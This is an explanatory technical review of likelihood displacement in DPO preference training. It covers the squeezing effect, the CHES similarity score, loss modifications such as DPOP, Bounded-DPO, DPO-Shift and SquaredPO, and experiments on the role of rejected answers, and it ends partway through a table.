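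To find where the probability went, Ren built one more sequence for each prompt from the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen answer. This sequence kept gaining probability during DPO while the other answers lost it. The model wouldn't necessarily write this sequence, because each token follows the chosen answer's text and not the sequence's own earlier tokens. The result therefore shows that probability became more concentrated on the tokens that were already most likely, but it doesn't identify a particular bad answer that gained it. Ren connects this concentration with the repetitive text that models sometimes produce after DPO.

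A stronger test is to make the rejected answers more likely before DPO, which should reduce the problem if it comes from penalising unlikely answers. Ren ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before the usual DPO, and other answers then lost probability more slowly. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons with either ChatGPT or Claude as judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%. The results fit the explanation, but the extended SFT also trained the model on twice as many answers, which could have helped for other reasons.

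### Does the chosen answer cancel the squeeze?

DPO pairs every penalty on a rejected answer with an equally weighted push towards the chosen one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) argue that this pairing undermines the squeezing effect as an explanation for DPO's behaviour.

If "4" is the chosen token and "3" the rejected one, penalising "3" raises every other logit in proportion to its token's probability, and rewarding "4" lowers every other logit in the same proportion. These changes cancel, leaving only a rise of 1 in the logit for "4" and a fall of 1 in the logit for "3". The probability of "4", the right answer, rises from 0.30 to 0.54, and that of "5" falls from 0.60 to 0.40. Razin and colleagues prove that in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, with one-token answers and only the final layer learning, the chosen answer never loses probability.

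Ren accepts this in the thesis but argues that the cancellation is incomplete for longer answers, because it works only where the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text. For example, one of Alice's answers begins "3 + 2 = 5, and 5 − 1" and another begins "3 + 2 = 5. She has". The answers diverge after the first "5", so a penalty on a later token in the wrong answer has no matching reward in the same context.

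He tested this on a toy model that predicts one of 16 tokens from the token before it. Training on random sequences as good examples made its predictions flatter. When he added an equal number of random sequences as bad examples, with equal and opposite weights, the predictions became more concentrated, so squeezing can still happen when bad examples are paired with good ones. But random sequences have none of the structure of real answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss in real DPO runs comes from squeezing.

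### When "No" over "Never" produces "Yes"

Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for the wider phenomenon, in which the preference loss improves while the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls. Earlier researchers had attributed it to limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples or tokens, or the SFT that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these is necessary by reducing the problem to one prompt and two one-token answers.

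Their prompts each contained a statement, and the model had to answer whether it agreed. They first gave three small open models one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs, along with notable tokens that gained:

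| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "No" | "Yes" in several forms |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
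| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The fall happened in every run. It also happened without the initial SFT, and when IPO replaced DPO. So the fall doesn't require any of the causes proposed earlier, although larger datasets can make displacement worse.

The harm depends mainly on which outputs gain probability, not on how much the preferred output loses. When training preferred "Yes" to "No", Llama-3-8B lost almost all of its probability for "Yes", but the notable gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes", and a user would hardly notice the change. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the outputs that gain are about as good as the preferred one. They call it catastrophic when those outputs are much worse, as when a model trained to say "No" instead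 of "Never" becomes more likely to say "Yes". They argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic for a maths problem with one correct result, because few other answers are acceptable. On an open question, such as how to spend a free afternoon, a model can lose one good answer and still give another.

In all six pairs the chosen and rejected tokens followed exactly the same text, so Ren's argument about diverging answers can't explain these results. Razin and colleagues trace them to a part of the model that the softmax calculation held fixed. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden vector. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector in the direction

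vector of the chosen token − vector of the rejected token

and this changes the logit of every token whose vector has some component in that direction.

An invented example with one-number vectors shows how this can go wrong. The number measures agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1 − (−2) = +1, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases the hidden number. An increase of 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2. If the model started with probabilities of 0.90 for "No" and 0.05 for each of the others, it now has 0.70 for "No", 0.29 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "Never". The preference loss has improved because "No" went from 18 to 49 times as likely as "Never", even though "No" became less likely overall and "Yes" more likely.

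Real vectors have far more dimensions, and training also changes the token vectors. Razin and colleagues show more generally that the chosen token loses more probability when its vector is closely aligned with the rejected token's vector, and when the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two. The theory treats hidden vectors as if training could set each one freely. It describes the direction of change at one instant, so it doesn't predict where a full training run will end.

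### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer answers, the hidden vectors at all positions matter. Razin and colleagues combine them into a score, CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity), which estimates how strongly a pair will displace the chosen answer. Add up the model's hidden vectors across all positions in the chosen answer and call the total C. Do the same for the rejected answer and call it R. Then

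CHES = C · R − C · C

where the dot means the inner product. If C is (3, 1) and R is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If R is (−1, 2), the score is −1 − 10 = −11. A higher score means that the two answers are more alike to the model, and the theory predicts more displacement.

To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues scored every pair in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and drew five subsets of 512 pairs each, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B separately on each subset. In all three models, each higher-scoring subset produced more displacement than the one below it. The chosen answers gained probability in the low-scoring subsets and lost a great deal in the high-scoring ones. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the experiment on a second dataset, and with IPO.

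Two simpler measures, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and the similarity of the last hidden vectors alone, did not identify the harmful pairs. So two answers can share most of their words without causing much displacement, and a developer can't find the harmful pairs by comparing texts.

The score has a length bias. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms and gets a higher score. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data using a version that corrects for the lengths of both answers.

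### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result comes from an attempt to make two chat models safer. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused most dangerous requests, and the researchers tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test collection. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

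Both models refused less after DPO. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the drop did not come from a trade-off between refusal and helpfulness.

The likely cause is the composition of the pairs. Because the models already refused often, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training then penalised one refusal for being slightly worse than another, much as it penalised "Never" in favour of "No" in the small experiment, and some of the probability went to compliance. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals was not the cause. Training only on pairs with two refusals reduced refusals, and so did training only on pairs with two compliant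 answers.

On-policy sampling also didn't prevent severe displacement in these results. The model being trained had written every rejected answer itself, so training didn't start by penalizing the very unlikely outputs that drive the squeezing effect. However, the answers were sampled before training and became less typical of the model's outputs as DPO went on.

Razin and colleagues compared two ways to prevent the drop in refusals. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer to the loss prevented it. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, with the loss unchanged, raised the refusal rate by more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave comparable results, but beyond that refusals fell again.

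However, pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, so the filter also made the data clearer about what to refuse. That clarity may explain some of the advantage, and a developer with reliable labels could get part of that advantage by dropping the ties. Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labeled answers from a varied set of models. This raised the probability of the chosen answers and did not lower that of refusals. Off-policy data did better here than the models' own samples because its pairs were more distinct.

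### What later work confirms and limits

Both accounts date from 2024 and rely on language models of at most 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement is common. They suggest that displacement is often benign when models are trained to follow instructions, because DPO had already made many models better at this.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a DPO update on a single pair can work as the method's designers intended. The update made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, and it barely changed the probability of most other answers. An answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When one update used a whole dataset of pairs, many chosen answers became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly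 to the fact that an update for one answer also affects answers with similar meanings.

This doesn't contradict the experiments with "No" and "Never", which ran DPO for longer and deliberately included tokens with similar meanings. But it suggests that a chosen answer can lose probability because of pairs it doesn't belong to. Ren explains long DPO runs similarly: the penalty from any one unrelated pair is weak, but thousands together can outweigh the one pair that raises the answer's probability. A developer who checks each pair only for similarity between its own two answers would miss this effect.

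Support for the squeezing effect in larger models is indirect. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reduced the penalty on rejected outputs that were already very unlikely. A 72-billion-parameter vision-language model trained this way wrote better image captions than the same model trained with ordinary DPO. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's step-by-step analysis to a different problem, models that refuse harmless requests.

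A milder form of displacement also appears in GRPO, even though it trains on freshly sampled outputs. Ren's thesis describes cases in which correct answers gain very little probability during training or even lose some. Ren, Wenlong Deng and their coauthors call this lazy likelihood displacement. They trace it to particular tokens in the wrong answers, because penalizing those tokens also makes the correct answers less likely.

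## How do developers keep the penalty from damaging good answers?

DPO gave the same loss to result A, in which Alice's right answer became more likely, and to result B, in which that answer lost most of its probability. Some fixes add a term to keep the chosen answer's probability high. Others weaken the penalty on the rejected answer or change how the loss measures distance from the reference model.

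However, a fall in the chosen answers' probability can be a normal result of training. Developers usually run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO and use the result as the reference model. If SFT has fully converged, it has already raised the average log-probability of those answers as far as it can, so almost any later change will lower it. *From r to Q* (2024) makes this argument and supports it with experiments in which the chosen answers lost probability when SFT came before DPO and showed little trend when it didn't. A repair therefore has to improve the answers the model writes, and raising the probability of the chosen answers doesn't by itself prove that it has.

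### Holding the chosen answer up

The simplest repair adds ordinary SFT on the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

DPO loss − α · log p(chosen)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the loss on Alice's pair falls from 2.30 before training to 0.92 in result A, but rises to 3.92 in result B. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trace the added term to several works from 2024, including Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 340B model.

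Another of those works, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), tested the SFT term on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without the term, the chosen answers became less likely during DPO, especially if the model had already had SFT on them. Adding it prevented this and improved the model's performance. Repeated rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 55.6% to 81.6%, but much of that gain had other causes. The penalty was still useful, because SFT on the chosen answers alone also made the rejected ones more likely.

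α is hard to choose. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight on the chosen answer starts at 0.05 and then fades, while the SFT term's weight stays at α. With α = 1, the SFT term starts with 20 times DPO's weight, and its share of the update grows from there. *3D-Properties* (2024) counts this as an advantage, since the chosen answer can keep improving after DPO's weight has faded. Cho and colleagues object that the constant SFT weight can move the policy far from the reference model.

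One experiment trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, a deliberately extreme setting. Under plain DPO, the chosen and rejected answers both lost probability. With an SFT term added at weight α = 1, the chosen answers' probability approached 1, and the policy moved far from the reference model. A smaller α avoids this but may not correct the drop in probability. In plots of the loss for a single pair, α = 0.1 still looked much like plain DPO.

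DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies its correction only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues give the loss as

−log σ(β · gap − λ · β · max(0, −c))

where c = log(p / p_ref) for the chosen answer and λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 5, result A keeps its loss of 0.313, while the loss in result B goes back up to 0.693, its value before training.

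DPOP penalizes a drop in the chosen answer's probability but doesn't rule it out. With λ = 5, the loss still improves if the chosen answer's log-probability drops by 1 and the rejected answer's drops by more than 6. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so the rejected answer's can always drop enough to offset the penalty. Cho and colleagues tested DPOP on a toy problem with four prompts and four possible answers to each. It stopped the chosen answers from losing probability, but one of them barely gained any, and DPOP failed to suppress some answers outside the pairs. It did better on the Qwen model, where it raised the chosen answers' probability while staying close to the reference model.

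### Weakening the penalty on the rejected answer

Bounded-DPO, Cho and colleagues' own method, limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected answer. Wherever DPO uses the policy's probability for that answer, Bounded-DPO uses a mixture:

λ · p + (1 − λ) · p_ref

With λ = 0.5, the mixture never falls below half the reference probability, however unlikely the rejected answer becomes. Lowering that answer's probability can therefore widen the gap by at most log 2, or 0.69. The loss on Alice's pair is 0.612 in result A and 0.761 in result B, so result B now has a higher loss than no training.

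The mixture also guarantees that the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability, as long as the loss on that pair never rises above its starting value. For Alice's right answer, that means at least 0.10. But the proof covers training on one pair. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one of them rises.

The drawback is a smaller margin between the two answers. Bounded-DPO multiplies DPO's push on the rejected answer by the policy's share of the mixture. With λ = 0.5, this factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.09 once the answer is ten times less likely, and 0.001 once it is a thousand times less likely. The factor shrinks in the same way as NPO's weight with β = 1, so the loss soon nearly stops pushing the rejected answer down.

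Cho and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models. They measured instruction-following with IFEval, a set of 541 instructions, after training on UltraFeedback, and mathematics with GSM8K after training on a dataset of reasoning problems. All scores are percentages:

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
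| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO has the best score in every column, and it also beat DPO at every other value of λ tested. But each setting was run only once. With 541 instructions, a score near 27% has a standard error of almost two points, which is about the size of Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO. The methods that keep the chosen answer's probability from falling had mixed results. The SFT term slightly lowered the maths score, and DPOP slightly lowered the 7B model's instruction score.

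Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the penalty by multiplying the rejected answer's part of the gap by a number f between 0 and 1:

−log σ(β · [log(p / p_ref) for chosen − f · log(p / p_ref) for rejected])

With f = 0.9, the loss on Alice's pair is 0.338 in result A and 0.347 in result B. Result B's loss is now slightly worse, but it is still far below the starting value of 0.693. DPO-Shift therefore relies on reducing the push against the rejected answer at each update.

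DPO-Shift multiplies DPO's penalty on the rejected answer by a factor f. Yang and colleagues show that, compared with a DPO update, this changes the chosen answer's log-probability by an amount proportional to (1 − f) times the inner product of the two answers' gradients. A weaker penalty (f below 1) therefore helps the chosen answer when the inner product is positive, which means that lowering one answer's probability also lowers the other's. Using Llama 3-8B after SFT, they found a positive inner product in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. By the same calculation, the weaker penalty would leave a smaller margin between the two answers than DPO does in 81.7% of pairs. When they set f to 1.05, making the penalty 5% stronger than DPO's, the model soon produced unreadable text.

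Their experiments confirmed that a smaller f left the chosen answers more likely, but the trained models put fewer test pairs in the right order. The researchers measured answer quality with MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scored out of 10. Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.12 with f = 0.5 and 6.74 with f = 0.9. Three of ten fixed values of f beat DPO on this model, but none did on Qwen 2-7B, where the best one tied. Some schedules that changed f during training did better.

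The setting f = 0.95 shows especially clearly that making chosen answers more probable does not always improve answer quality. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that, on a geometric average, each token had a probability of one in four. On held-out chosen answers, perplexity was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift, a very large recovery in probability. But on MT-Bench, DPO-Shift at this setting scored lower than DPO with Llama and the same as DPO with Qwen.

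DPO-Shift won direct comparisons with DPO when f was close to 1. However, the judge had to consider how close each answer came to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method that keeps the dataset's answers likely.

### Changing the distance from the reference model

DPO inherits from RLHF a particular measure of the policy's distance from the reference model, the KL divergence. It belongs to a family called f-divergences. For each possible output, let t = p / p_ref, the factor by which its probability has changed. The divergence is the sum over all outputs of p_ref · f(t), and f(t) = t · log t gives the KL divergence. (This f is a function and has nothing to do with the f in DPO-Shift.)

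Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, ask which functions prevent likelihood displacement. Swapping in another f turns DPO's loss into

−log σ(β · f′(t_chosen) − β · f′(t_rejected))

where f′ is the derivative of f. The derivation requires f′(t) to fall without limit as t approaches zero, which ensures that the best policy gives every output some probability. Their condition for resisting displacement is that f must have its minimum at t = 1 or higher.

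This happens because the loss contains only the chosen and rejected answers, although the distance penalty is supposed to cover every possible output. Pipano and colleagues prove that exactly the same loss follows from a flawed objective whose distance penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Under that objective, moving probability to an unseen answer carries no distance penalty.

If an unseen answer earns at least as much reward as the chosen one, as a reworded solution to Alice's problem might, the best policy keeps a dataset answer's t at or below the point where f is smallest. For t · log t, that point is 1/e, or about 0.37. The chosen answer then keeps at most 37% of its original probability, so "She has 4" would fall from 0.20 to 0.074 or less. A minimum at t = 1 removes this downward pull. Pipano and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient,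 and their theory describes the best policies under each objective, not the path that training takes.

They then chose a function that meets both conditions, f(t) = (log t)² / 2, and called the resulting loss SquaredPO. It replaces DPO's log t with (log t) / t, which in effect raises β for any answer that has become rarer. Suppose β = 0.01, the rejected answer has become 400 times rarer and the chosen answer hasn't changed. DPO's weight is still 97% of its starting value, whereas SquaredPO's gradient has practically vanished. SquaredPO's loss would be close to zero in both of Alice's results, so it doesn't favour result A over result B. It protects good answers largely by stopping the penalty much earlier than DPO does.

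In the main experiment, Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, updating only a small set of added parameters. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model. The table also includes χPO, an earlier loss whose f has its minimum at 0.57:

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
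| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

The chosen answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Among chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented damage from long training, but it barely improved on the starting model, and stopping DPO after one pass would have worked about as well. The researchers used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, which may have weakened its results.

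Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, also attribute the problem to the missing outputs, but they add them back to the loss. They split DPO's loss into a part that raises or lowers the probability of each judged answer and a part that keeps the policy near the reference model. The second part doesn't need judgments, so it can include answers that nobody judged. Their method, PRO, treats all the unjudged answers as one group, whose probability is one minus that of the judged answers. For Alice's pair, the group's probability starts at 0.55.

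With long answers, the bucket holds nearly all the probability both before and after training, so its t stays close to 1. Comparing each judged answer with the bucket therefore limits how far that answer's probability can move, whatever happens to the other answer in the pair. Guo and colleagues prove that if a best policy exists under this loss, it has definite probabilities for the judged answers as well as a definite gap between them. They report results equal to or better than DPO's. However, PRO can't control how probability moves among the answers inside the bucket.

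When the penalty applies only to the next token, a developer can control each alternative token separately. *Antislop* (2025) does this to remove overused phrases. Its loss raises several acceptable tokens above the rejected one and switches off once they lead by a set margin. It lets the logits of these tokens move somewhat but holds the rest of the vocabulary close to the reference model. In the earlier example, penalising "3" made the wrong answer "5" more likely, and this constraint would resist the change in the logit of "5".

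All these methods assume that DPO pushes too hard or for too long. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs where it stops too soon. Suppose the reference model finds the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the chosen one, and training has reduced that ratio to 2.7. The policy still finds the rejected answer more likely, but with β = 1 the weight DPO gives the pair has already dropped to less than a quarter of its starting value. On UltraFeedback, the reference model found the rejected answer more likely in about 45% of pairs, even when that model had already had preference training.

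HyPO, a loss proposed by Yuan and colleagues, treats the reference model as neutral on pairs where it ranks the rejected answer higher, so training keeps pushing the policy until it ranks the answers correctly. On all other pairs, HyPO is identical to DPO. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following tests. If they are right, weakening the penalty on every pair would protect some good answers but leave other mistakes uncorrected.

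### What published pipelines do

Several recent reports describe developers who kept the standard DPO loss and put more effort into selecting the pairs. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model that the video company Bilibili trained on more than 100,000 pairs. For writing tasks, the developers scored the chat model's own answers with a reward model and used the scores to assemble pairs. For instructions with specific constraints, people built and labelled the pairs. The developers trained the model for a single pass with standard DPO and β = 0.1.

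For safety, the developers tested both refusals written by people and refusals the model itself produced under a system prompt as the chosen answers. The model was very unlikely to produce the human refusals, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Its own refusals avoided both problems, so the developers used those. Li and colleagues describe this comparison only in words, but they give scores for the whole DPO stage, which improved writing and open-ended answers and left knowledge and reasoning almost unchanged.

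*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses β = 0.5 and sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, but doesn't compare these choices with alternatives. The developers of OLMo 2, a family of open models, divide each answer's log-ratio by its length, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses this version for OLMo 2 and several other open models, mostly with β = 5. For two 500-token answers, this is equivalent to β = 0.01 without dividing by length. Dividing by length reduces a bias towards long answers, but the chosen answer's probability can still fall because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' length-adjusted log-ratios.

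The sources of the rejected answers also vary. For OLMo 2's original pairs, several models wrote answers and a judge model ranked them, according to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026). The paper's own experiments use no judge and treat the larger model's answer as the better one. For *Deep-Reporter* (2026), a system that researches and writes long reports, the developers used about 8,000 human-curated records of successful work as the chosen examples. The rejected examples were the model's own attempts at the same tasks, which the developers treated as worse. If some of those attempts were good, training penalised them anyway.

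*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) removes such cases where it can. It trains a customer-service agent on pairs of paths that split at a particular action, and drops a pair if the benchmark's annotations mark the rejected action as correct or if the chosen path had already gone wrong before the split.

The same work tested 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length. One setting cut the agent's score on banking tasks to 0.01, and another damaged its performance on airline and retail tasks. The best guide to a good checkpoint was whether the chosen answers had become more likely than under the reference model. The margin and the share of pairs in the right order were less informative. This is consistent with the DPO-Shift results, because a measure can help a developer spot a damaged model even if it isn't a good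 target for further training.

A model can also do well on its training pairs without changing what it writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three attempts to use DPO to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. One attempt used training pairs from the model's own outputs, and with β = 0.1 the margin reached 1.0. If the margin is β times the gap, as is usual, the gap was 10, the same as in both of Alice's results. The model ranked almost every training pair correctly, yet it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The test was small, but it shows why developers need to read the model's outputs as well as track the loss.

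*Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models trained to write formal proofs, which a program can check. It compares versions of each model before DPO (the SFT version) and after it on the same problems. With 4 billion parameters, both versions solved 7,213 problems at least once, the DPO version alone solved another 25, and the SFT version alone solved another 8. With 27 billion parameters, the DPO version solved every problem the SFT version solved, plus 7 more, and the share of answers that passed verification rose by 4.6 percentage points.

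## In training on fixed preference pairs, what does the rejected half add?

More SFT on correct proofs might also have produced the extra proofs that Sequent-Prover's models found after DPO. A matched SFT run on the chosen answers alone would settle this, but researchers more often vary the quality of the rejected answers or compare families of methods.

### Early evidence for the penalty

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, took the second route. They sorted methods by whether training draws new answers from the current policy, and by whether it contains a "negative gradient", their term for negative learning:

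| | Only raises probabilities | Also lowers some |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | SFT on chosen answers | DPO, IPO |
| New answers from the current policy | repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning | PPO |

Methods that penalized rejected answers or trained on fresh samples tended to beat SFT on the chosen answers, and combining the two helped further. SFT on the chosen half could still work well if the starting model already tended to write good answers, but the penalty and the fresh samples mattered much more if it rarely did. Tajwar and colleagues tested both cases, first with ten-token sequences and a known reward, then with language models rewarded for very short answers or for answers of average length.

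Penalizing the rejected token can speed up learning because SFT on a chosen token lowers the rejected token's logit only in proportion to the rejected token's probability. If that probability drops from 0.60 to 0.05, this downward push becomes twelve times weaker. When DPO trains on the pair, the push weakens only as DPO's weight on the pair shrinks. Tajwar and colleagues describe the overall effect as "mode-seeking", meaning that the policy quickly concentrates on some of the good answers, whereas SFT trains it to cover all of them.

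The offline comparison between DPO and SFT on chosen answers is fair in its data, because both start from the same pairs. PPO uses more resources, since it needs a reward model and generates text throughout training. Much of the full-scale work used a model with only 1.4 billion parameters, and a second reward model in place of human judges.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim two months later in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new maths problems with solutions, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on them. They then compared three ways to gain more from training on the same problems.

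The first was rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept up to four different correct ones. Training on these improved performance about as much as doubling the number of problems. But a solution can reach the right number through a wrong or irrelevant step, and training on it teaches the model that step too. When the researchers kept the problems fixed and added more correct solutions, performance sometimes stopped improving or got worse.

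The second was standard DPO, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and one of the model's own wrong solutions as the rejected one. Its performance stayed mostly flat as the number of problems grew.

The third version, per-step DPO, changed where the rejected answer ends. The researchers looked for the "first pit" in each wrong solution, the first step from which the model could no longer be expected to recover. If Alice's model writes "3 + 2 = 5", it may still subtract the apple she gave away. Once it has written "She has 5", it almost never will. The rejected text ends at that step, so training doesn't penalise anything the model wrote after the mistake. Per-step DPO did as well as SFT on eight times as many synthetic problems.

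The eightfold figure is relative to SFT on the larger models' solutions. The gain is about fourfold relative to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which already doubled the value of each problem. Eight times the data also reduces errors by much less than eightfold, because extra problems helped so little. With SFT, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on the harder MATH problems, where D is the number of synthetic problems. If those curves hold over the whole range, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

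The comparison also controls for problems but not for compute. Finding the mistaken step means generating and checking many continuations from the middle of a solution, which SFT doesn't require. So the result doesn't show that wrong answers are generally worth eight times the data. They helped a great deal when a checker and extra sampling located the mistake, but hardly at all when DPO penalised the whole solution.

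Setlur and colleagues explain the difference through credit assignment, the problem of working out which step caused a failure. In reinforcement learning, a step's "advantage" is the change it makes to the chance of success. If the model finishes Alice's problem correctly 60% of the time after "3 + 2 = 5" but never after the next step, "She has 5", that next step has an advantage of −0.6. They prove that per-step DPO is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights steps by their advantages. Training this way can also lower the probability of a misleading step in a correct solution, if solutions that contain the step usually fail.

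Later work has kept parts of both results. The tool-calling agent described earlier trains on pairs that split at the deciding action, much like the first-pit idea. The advice to use the model's own answers needs more qualification, because two such answers can be too similar, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment.

### Better chosen answers or worse rejected ones

The experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which vary one half of each pair at a time, start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that has had SFT but no preference training. For each prompt, the researchers collected five answers and ranked them from best to worst with a reward model. They averaged each result over three runs. The table gives results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, with a correction for answer length:

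| Tier of the answer that varies | Chosen answer varies, worst answer rejected | Rejected answer varies, best answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | | 36.5 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Best | 36.5 | |

The model scored 12.7 before DPO. Improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer from high to worst added 2.9. The rejected answers covered a wider range of quality, with an average reward-model score that changed by 5.3 across the tiers, compared with 4.0 for the chosen answers. Changing the chosen answer therefore had about five times the effect per unit of reward-model score.

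On the other benchmarks, performance did not always rise with the quality of the chosen answer, although the paper says it did on every one. On GSM8K, for example, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.6% when the chosen answer improved from low to medium quality.

Changing one side of a pair also changes the gap in quality between the two sides, which could itself affect the results. So the researchers built further datasets that vary the gap and the quality of the chosen answer separately. Better chosen answers raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were held constant.

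These experiments make a good case for spending money on better chosen answers first. They can't show that rejected answers are useless, because every model trained on them. Even the "high" tier of rejected answers was worse than the best answer, so the pairs always favored the better answer. The experiments measure the effect of making rejected answers slightly better, but they don't test the effect of removing them.

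### What the formula implies

The paper also offers a theory. Let q_w be the probability that an answer appears as the chosen one for a prompt, and q_l the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two answers are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

p_ref · (q_w / q_l)^(1/β)

Training makes an answer more likely if it is more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones. The paper uses this to argue that the details of the rejected half often don't matter. If the chosen answers to Alice's problem never end in "6" or "3", it makes little difference which of the two the rejected answers contain, because the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is close to zero for both.

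The same formula also shows how the rejected half can be decisive. Suppose the reference model gives "5" a probability of 0.60 and "4" a probability of 0.30, and the labels are so noisy that the chosen answers are split equally between the two. The optimal policy depends on what the rejected answers look like:

| Rejected answers | β | Probability of "4" relative to "4" and "5" together |
|---|---|---|
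| "5" twice as often as "4", as in the reference model | 1 | 50% |
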